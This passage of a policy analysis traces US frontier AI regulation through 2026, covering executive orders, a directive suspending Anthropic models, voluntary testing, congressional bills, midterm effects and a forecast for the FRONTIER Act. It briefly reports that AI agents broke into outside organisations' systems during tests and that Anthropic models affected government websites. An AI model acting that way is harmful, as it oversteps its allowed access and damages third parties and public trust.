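3. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before sending the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

A company that planned to send a model to its partners on 1 September could therefore let officials test it from 2 August. The test covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. Biden's order required companies to report on models above a published threshold of computing power, whereas Trump's order made the threshold secret and cooperation optional.

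Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* considered it far from a U-turn, because it still attacks burdensome regulation and one section states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that this clause ruled out an AI equivalent of the drug regulator, but that the rest of the section created much of what such a regulator would need.

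The German Marshall Fund describes the text more accurately. But the clause limits only what that section of the order authorises, and officials used one of the government's other powers ten days later.

### Voluntary tests and compulsory orders

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.

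The directive's legal basis was doubtful. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But chatbot users see the model's answers, not the model. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review points out that the directive targeted the models without identifying which of their answers would contain controlled technology.

In late June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and officials approved each one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said this vetting was "not voluntary at all". He also warned that officials could use such orders against companies they disliked, in comments to Politico reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

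Some executives who had supported Trump because he promised deregulation later asked for formal rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they told Politico his case-by-case decisions did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. This change in their stated position had little to do with safety; they wanted to know in advance what the government would demand.

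The June order had given agencies 60 days to design the voluntary system. On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished, but it did not release the document, its testing metrics or a starting date, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It also would not say who had seen the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

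Officials showed the framework to more than ten companies at a closed meeting the next day. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. The framework left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a serious gap because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies people have already made.

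The subject had become more urgent in the meantime. The framework came weeks after AI agents breached companies, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to judge models and why it had restricted Anthropic's models. They wanted Congress to replace temporary orders with public rules.

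CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had not published the framework by 10 September. Officials may have good reasons to keep a test of hacking ability secret, since publishing it could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. Those reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework, such as who must answer to whom and when testing starts.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's "AISN #81" (September 2026).

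Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. His reply probably gave the warning much of its force, because he was responsible for the research in question and, as a current employee, was harder to dismiss as disgruntled than someone who had quit.

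Public attention surged. By 14 September, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Two days later, Janssen described a backlash that had put the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the nationalist strategist Steve Bannon on the same side (2026, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*). Bannon had already called for compulsory testing in May, so he, at least, had not changed his mind because of Coxon.

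The earlier breaches help explain why one resignation, Coxon's, had such an effect. In Boydstun's terms, a summer of incidents had already supplied the "fuel" when the resignation supplied the "heat".

### Did someone orchestrate the alarm?

In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated" and called the panic a political ploy.

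Anthropic had something to gain. A month before Coxon resigned, it was already asking for compulsory tests, independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous models from deployment. It had also given $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit whose network supported candidates who favoured AI rules. The resignation came eight weeks before an election, and a senior Anthropic employee publicly agreed with it.

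But Coxon accused Anthropic as well as its rivals, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan was an odd message for a company preparing to go public. Much of the political activity had also started earlier. The House had a bipartisan draft in June, and the Senate Commerce Committee had scheduled and cancelled a session to consider AI legislation before its August recess.

Anthropic's conduct in October doesn't look like a disciplined campaign either. The company had broadly opposed overriding state AI laws, but it circulated a bill that would have done so and then retreated from parts of it, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

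A motive is weak evidence of a plan, and messages between Coxon and the company's managers would be much stronger. Sacks had interests of his own. Executives at his venture capital firm were directors of a group called Innovation Council Action, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). Most likely, Anthropic and its allies used an alarm they had not arranged, as the people Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs often do. Even proof of coordination would not establish whether Coxon was right about the danger.

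### The Senate's power to block

On 11 September Reuters reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill for the most advanced models. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how strong this power would be or published any text.

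The talks involved two Republicans, majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Cruz had supported the failed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but he was now willing to discuss blocking models. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have accepted federal controls because the draft would also override state laws, which he had wanted all along.

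The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The obvious candidates were at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed federal testing institute within the Commerce Department's NIST.

That arrangement raises doubts about the centre's independence, because the department that would supervise the tests had ordered Anthropic to suspend two models on disputed legal grounds. The June order also moved control slightly closer to politics. The May draft had told agencies to consult the director of NIST, but the signed version names the commerce secretary, who acts through that director. A company might suspect a political motive if the centre declared its model unsafe, and critics might suspect a favour if the model passed.

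Frazier and Rozenshtein also ask whether the centre has enough staff. They cite a three-month period in which companies released six models. If officials had spent the draft order's 90 days reviewing each model, they could have had six reviews running at once.

Google proposed separating testing from the department by giving it to an independent body that the industry would support and the government would oversee. This would reduce political influence but could make the testers dependent on the companies they test. A public law with fixed criteria and a right of appeal would help with both problems. The Senate draft included the right of appeal.

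### Rival plans in the House

The main House proposal began as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, and two more members from each party joined them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) sets out its main terms:

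- Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework.
- The framework would cover catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
- Companies that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day.
- For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use them.

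Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would still enforce the standards. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", arguing that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. The three-year limit partly addresses his objection, but three years is a long time in a field where the government's main concern changed within weeks of one model's release.

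By early August Obernolte and Trahan had a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Two progressive Democrats, Greg Casar and Sara Jacobs, instead proposed a bill that month to protect workers from AI, and Sanders's allies supported moratoriums. More business-friendly Democrats preferred to slow advanced AI development rather than ban it, and to make data centre owners sign agreements that benefit local communities. These members could all call themselves critics of AI, but they disagreed about whether to prevent a catastrophe, protect jobs or stop construction.

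The companies disagreed too. OpenAI wanted one federal law to replace the state laws. In August Anthropic said it would accept that only if the federal law was at least as strong. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia defended open-weight models and opposed early restrictions on the models themselves.

### Trump refuses to go further

Trump dismissed the September warnings as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). Later that month he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) noted that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, took a different position.

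The White House met the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in late September, then announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with their companies. The companies promised independent audits and stronger internal controls, but the commitment is "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that this kept the United States relying on self-regulation.

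The commitment did little to restore trust. Amodei had attended the meeting without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about them on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. One official said the company had been "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it finished its reviews.

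Both parties had become hostile to AI executives by then, for different reasons. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". A count of hostile statements would group the two together, even though Khanna thought the companies took too many risks and Moreno thought they talked about risk too much.

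### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and flipped more than 40 House seats. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published the next day in the AI newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

Others thought AI mattered more. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that anger about data centres helped shape key races. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a voter can name several major factors and would often have chosen the same party without one of them. The question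 also combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of noise or electricity bills.

Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups that wanted stronger rules or opposed the industry's influence spent $44.4 million of this, and groups closer to the industry spent $27.9 million.

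| Group | Main supporters | General election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Lost its three main competitive races; won in safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Democratic donors, technology workers, teachers' unions | Every candidate they opposed lost |

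The eleven wins out of eleven that Gage counts in the last row involve only ten candidates, because both groups opposed Jon Husted. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans. If each candidate had a 75% chance of losing anyway and the races were independent, all ten would lose only about 6% of the time. But a national swing moves races together, which makes ten losses much more likely. Gage also warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the swing.

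Public First is a better comparison because its network backed candidates from both parties. Gage lists four Democrats it backed, all of whom won, and five Republicans, of whom only Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If support for AI safety had moved many votes, it should have helped the Republicans too. Party seems to have mattered far more, though nine races are a small sample and the candidates faced different opponents.

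Data centres are the clearest exception. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, nearly half of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes show broad opposition to unchecked building, including in places that Republicans usually win, but they are weak evidence of whether voters want the government to test models before release.

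Politicians can still act on a mandate that voters did not clearly give. Trahan argued on 1 December that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026). Her party had not agreed on what to deliver. "There is no plan," one Democratic insider told Irwin and her colleagues.

### Changed minds, new members and more attention

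The clearest converts were executives who had supported deregulation and then asked for formal rules. Trump changed course only partly, signing an order 12 days after rejecting a similar one but then resisting any legal requirements. Cruz may also have changed his mind. Bessent and Wiles seem to have joined the debate rather than switched sides, so the first shift came mostly from a change in who was advising the president.

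September's shift was mainly in how much attention frontier AI received. Coxon's warning gave people who already favoured rules a much larger audience and made Congress's unfinished work urgent. It may also have changed some legislators' minds, but finding out how many would require comparing what named members said before and after the warning.

In November, voters elected replacements for some members. The new members include Scott Wiener, who sponsored both of California's frontier AI bills and had Public First's support. The winners would not take office until January 2027, so they could not have caused any of the year's earlier changes.

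### What was binding by December

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by 6 December 2026. The binding rules for developers came mainly from the European Union and from state laws such as California's SB 53.

| Measure | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order of 2 June | Binding on federal agencies, not on AI companies |
| Government access for up to 30 days | Voluntary |
| August testing framework | Voluntary |
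| Directive against Anthropic's models | Compulsory from 12 June, withdrawn on 30 June |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Voluntary |
| Senate bill with a power to block models | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, not passed |
| Local data centre measures | Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41; they concern buildings, not models |

The voluntary measures can still constrain companies. A developer that refuses to share a model knows what happened to Anthropic in June. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a security risk. But that pressure depends on who is in the White House and what they think of the company, and the public cannot check whether officials treat every developer alike.

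## When will openings for frontier AI rules come, and how long will they last?

Pressure from the White House can end with one president's term, so people who want lasting rules are looking to Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Senator Chris Van Hollen then challenged Chuck Schumer for majority leader. Van Hollen's plan includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) released a letter asking both men for a "day-one plan" on AI and suggesting a select committee on the subject. The earlier cases can help estimate how much time the new majority has, but only as far as frontier AI resembles them.

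### Likenesses and differences

Frontier AI has resembled earlier reversals in several ways. Critics made their case for years before officials responded. Officials who could act alone moved first, while Congress was still drafting legislation. People new to the debate mattered more than people who changed their minds.

Public concern about AI also resembles concern about social media more than concern about risk scores, because many people expect AI to affect them personally. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. By Downs's reasoning, such wide concern should fade slowly. But Americans' worries include jobs, children's safety and privacy,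 so concern could last for years without focusing on the risks that frontier rules address.

Five differences limit the comparison.

| Difference | Likely effect on speed | Likely effect on durability |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers | Faster, since officials can deal with each company directly | Lower, since each company can afford to keep fighting a rule |
| National security interests | Faster for orders, slower for laws that opponents say would help China | Higher for security agencies' powers, lower for companies' duties |
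| Fast technical change | Faster, since new models keep reviving attention | Lower, since tests and thresholds go out of date |
| Disputed future harm | Slower until something goes wrong | Lower, since nobody knows whom the rule protected |
| No simple non-AI alternative | Slower for models already in use | Lower for bans, higher for conditions on use |

Some of these predictions could prove wrong. Having only a small number of developers in the industry might help a rule last if some of them come to prefer it, because a company that already pays for audits would like its rivals to pay too.

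The lack of an alternative matters most once people depend on a model. England had teachers' grades to fall back on, but a business that has built its software around a frontier model can't easily go back to working without one. But if the government delays a new model, customers keep using the old one. Rules about release should therefore be easier to adopt and keep than rules that take a model away.

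### The case against waiting for a shock

Some campaigners expect a disaster or near miss to win the argument for them. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives three reasons not to rely on this.

A useful shock may never come. If safeguards stop amateurs from misusing AI, the first to succeed may be a determined group that causes enormous harm, with no smaller incident beforehand. Near-misses seldom make national news. Job losses could also build up so gradually that no single month looks alarming.

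People may also fail to recognise a shock when it happens. After a cyberattack, officials restore services and strengthen firewalls, but may learn only much later that the attackers used AI. Leicht points out that serious discussion of whether Covid had leaked from a laboratory started years after the pandemic began.

His third reason is that a shock may draw attention to the wrong problem. If a deepfake caused a stock market panic, legislators would write rules for deepfakes. If unemployment rose, they would turn to unions and employers, not to people who study frontier models. Leicht compares such responses to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications along the German border that German forces went around in 1940. He thinks the first big shock will matter most, because politicians will then take positions and defend them.

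Events in 2026 partly contradict the first reason and support the third. Claude Mythos alarmed the Treasury and the Federal Reserve before anyone had used it in a major attack, so a near-miss can be enough to prompt rules if it frightens powerful people. But testing under the resulting order covers only hacking. The AI question that many voters could decide directly was whether to allow a data centre nearby.

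Leicht's claim about the first shock looks too strong. Views about social media hardened after 2016, but the later campaign for child safety produced far more American legislation than the scandal over fake news.

### Preparing before a crisis

Other writers accept that shocks open windows but think they mainly help people whose proposals are ready. The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gives three American examples:

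- Congress passed the bank rescue of 2008 within days, largely on terms the Treasury had drafted months before.
- After the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks.
- A commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020. A 2022 law that requires companies to report cyberattacks drew heavily on them.

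All three proposals came from inside government or through close ties to it, as gabsherm acknowledges. So outside advocates would need to know the staff who draft bills and give them a short, workable text before the crisis.

The examples support the claim that preparation helps, but a law passed in every case, so they cannot show how much it helps. Their timing also varies, from days for the bank rescue to more than a year for the reporting law.

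A proposal that is ready when a crisis comes may still be a poor fit for it. Legislators have little time to check whether an old plan solves the new problem, and they tend to concentrate on whatever has just gone wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, describes how this happened with internet security.

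In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris under a computer fraud law passed two years earlier. But the network weaknesses that researchers had warned about long before remained, and they became harder to fix as commercial users joined.

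### The case for acting early

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should act while basic design choices are still open, and warn that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". They recognise the "evidence dilemma" described in an international scientific report on AI safety. A government may adopt useless rules if it acts on limited evidence, but may be too late if it waits for stronger evidence.

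They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure, reporting of harmful incidents, whistleblower protection and outside testing. These rules will have imposed a relatively small burden if the danger turns out to be small, and officials will find out sooner if it is large. Incident reporting also addresses some of Leicht's concerns, because it makes officials more likely to notice when AI has contributed to an attack.

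The argument relies on cases where delay did harm, and hindsight makes such cases easy to find. An early choice can also lock in a mistake, as Bommasani and colleagues' own account of tobacco shows. The first American warning on cigarette packs, in 1966, was a single line stating that smoking "may be hazardous", which was what the companies had lobbied for. Weak federal rules then overrode stronger efforts by the states. An early federal law on frontier AI could do the same if it set a low standard and stopped states from going further.

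Acting early is thus a better argument for modest rules that legislators can strengthen later than for a comprehensive settlement.

### What happened after early action in policy games

No country has regulated frontier AI for long enough to show whether attention to safety lasts after strong early action, so some researchers have looked for clues in games. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies competing to build extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When players took strong action on safety early, attention sometimes moved to other goals in later turns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that real governments might also become complacent and return to the subject only after a "warning shot".

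They also found that government players mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation while the companies were close to automating jobs on a large scale.

This is weak evidence for predicting what Congress will do. The study gives no rate, only "sometimes". It relies on the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game, ruled on the players' policy moves and co-wrote the paper. Written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and such players probably care more about AI safety than most politicians do. Games average about four and a half hours, and players may change the subject just to try something new.

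The observation fits Downs's cycle and is worth testing, but it cannot tell us how quickly real attention will fade.

### Is a short window a useful check on panic?

If an alarm is false or exaggerated, a short window for legislation can prevent a bad law. For example, a legislature that had acted in the first week of the Apple Card controversy would have regulated a problem that the later investigation did not find. Availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it, are a more general reason for delay.

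The drawback of delay is that true alarms can fade along with false ones. Robodebt's critics were right in 2016, but the government outlasted the outcry. A short opening also favours whoever already has draft rules, which may be the industry.

In the United States, a short legislative window also mostly restrains legislation, when executive action needs the check more. Congress is slow, but it debates bills in public and courts can review the result. The president and his officials can act within days, as they did against Anthropic in June 2026, and a short legislative window did nothing to prevent that. A better safeguard against panic would let officials impose brief emergency limits, require them to give reasons, and make the limits expire unless a court or legislature renews them.

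### Leicht's forecast so far

In early 2026, Leicht predicted in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026) that Congress would be deadlocked until the midterms and that a brief window would open after the new members took office. He expected the window to close around late 2027, when candidates began preparing for the presidential primaries. Before the midterms, Democrats would have little reason to compromise, because they could expect better terms in the next Congress. Once the primaries approached, candidates in both parties would want to campaign on AI and would gain little from settling the issue.

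The first part was largely right, since Congress passed no frontier law before the election, even after the alarm of September. At the height of that alarm, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the midterms as "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill would probably be impossible even in the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

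Leicht also expected Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, to lose his congressional primary. Bores lost after an AI super PAC spent millions against him, according to The New Republic.

Leicht's predictions were less accurate outside Congress. He expected much politics and little policy that year, but Trump issued an order on frontier models and restricted some of them. Illinois also joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Leicht did not foresee how much one model's hacking ability would influence the White House. He also assumed the next Congress would have thin majorities that a few defectors could block, but Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, according to Hickenlooper's letter.

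His main prediction, that a window will open in early 2027, remains untested. The contest to lead the Senate Democrats is a good sign, because the candidates are competing over AI plans. But a leader's interest in AI doesn't guarantee new rules. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, held nine private forums on AI for senators, but the resulting report mainly emphasised funding, and many bills stalled. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the secrecy, while Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving negotiations. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the Kids Online Safety Act also stalled after public hearings.

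### Why the earlier cases give no reliable average

Across the twelve earlier episodes, the average time from the trigger to the first formal act was about twelve months, but this average is of little use for planning because it depends heavily on a few slow cases. The median was about four months, and without the four slowest cases the average falls to about two.

More cases of the same kind would not solve the problem. The list leaves out controversies that came to nothing, groups a governor's order with a state legislature's vote, and includes episodes that influenced one another. It also measures how long officials took to respond, not how long they could have taken. England's ministers dropped the grading algorithm on the fourth day, for example, and nobody knows how many more weeks they had.

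After a serious AI incident, an opening for executive action might last between two weeks and three months. Trump signed his order eight weeks after regulators summoned the banks over Mythos, and the companies made their joint commitment within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation. The opening in Congress could last six to twelve months from January 2027. It would last about six months if other business crowds AI out by the summer, and about twelve if AI stays on the agenda until the primaries displace it.

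### A forecast for the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is a good proposal to forecast because it has sponsors from both parties and a detailed text. The bill, introduced in July 2026, would set duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Large developers would face annual outside audits, and the commerce secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk. Breaking such an order could cost a company up to $10 million.

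The sponsors had narrowed the part that overrides state laws, which won over some critics of their June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, a policy group, called the revised proposal the strongest on AI safety to date, in comments that Capitol Releases reproduces. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation still wanted changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

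Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2027, the United States will have a law that requires outside audits of the largest developers and lets an official suspend a dangerous model. Several things would have to happen first:

1. Sponsors reintroduce the bill, because it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027.
2. The House passes it, which requires a deal on state laws.
3. The Senate passes it. Ending debate normally takes 60 votes, so even 56 Democrats would need four Republicans.
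4. Trump signs it or lets it become law. Otherwise two-thirds of each chamber must override his veto, which would take at least 11 Republican senators.

The table gives rough judgements, not measurements. Multiplying the two chances in each row gives the chance of a law.

| What happens in 2027 | Both chambers pass it | It becomes law if passed | Chance of a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the events below | 25–45% | 40–70% | 10–32% |
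| Trump promises a veto | 20–35% | 10–20% | 2–7% |
| A serious incident that investigators quickly trace to a frontier model | 45–70% | 60–85% | 27–60% |
| Partisan sorting over audits and state laws | 10–20% | 30–50% | 3–10% |

In the first row, the new majority and the bill's Republican sponsors make passage plausible. The estimate stays below 50% because Congress has been trying and failing to pass a law on self-driving cars since 2017, and because some Democrats may not want to give Trump's commerce secretary the power to suspend models. Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But he also wants to limit state AI laws, which the bill would partly do. Leicht thinks a veto would hurt Vice President Vance's chances in 2028, which is another reason Trump might sign.

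A promised veto hurts the bill's chances most at the last step, because few Republican senators are likely to vote to override Trump. Partisan sorting hurts them more at an earlier step, because the sponsors may not find four Republican votes in the Senate if Republicans come to see audits as a Democratic cause. Weakening the limits on state laws to please Democrats would make those votes harder to find and give Trump less reason to sign.

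An incident would help at both steps, provided people could see that AI had caused it. It could also change the bill. After a cyberattack, for example, Congress might pass a narrow law on hacking and drop the audits, which would count as a failure here.

To combine the rows, suppose that the first has a 35% chance of describing 2027, a veto promise 25%, an incident 15% and sorting 25%, and that they don't overlap, though in reality they could. The overall chance of a law is then between 9% and 24%, with a midpoint of about 17%. Incidents account for about two-fifths of that midpoint despite their 15% chance, so a law would be more likely if a major incident were much more likely than assumed here.

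The estimate should also change as the year passes. If neither chamber has moved a bill out of committee by August 2027 and no major incident has occurred, the chance of a law that year is probably below 5%.
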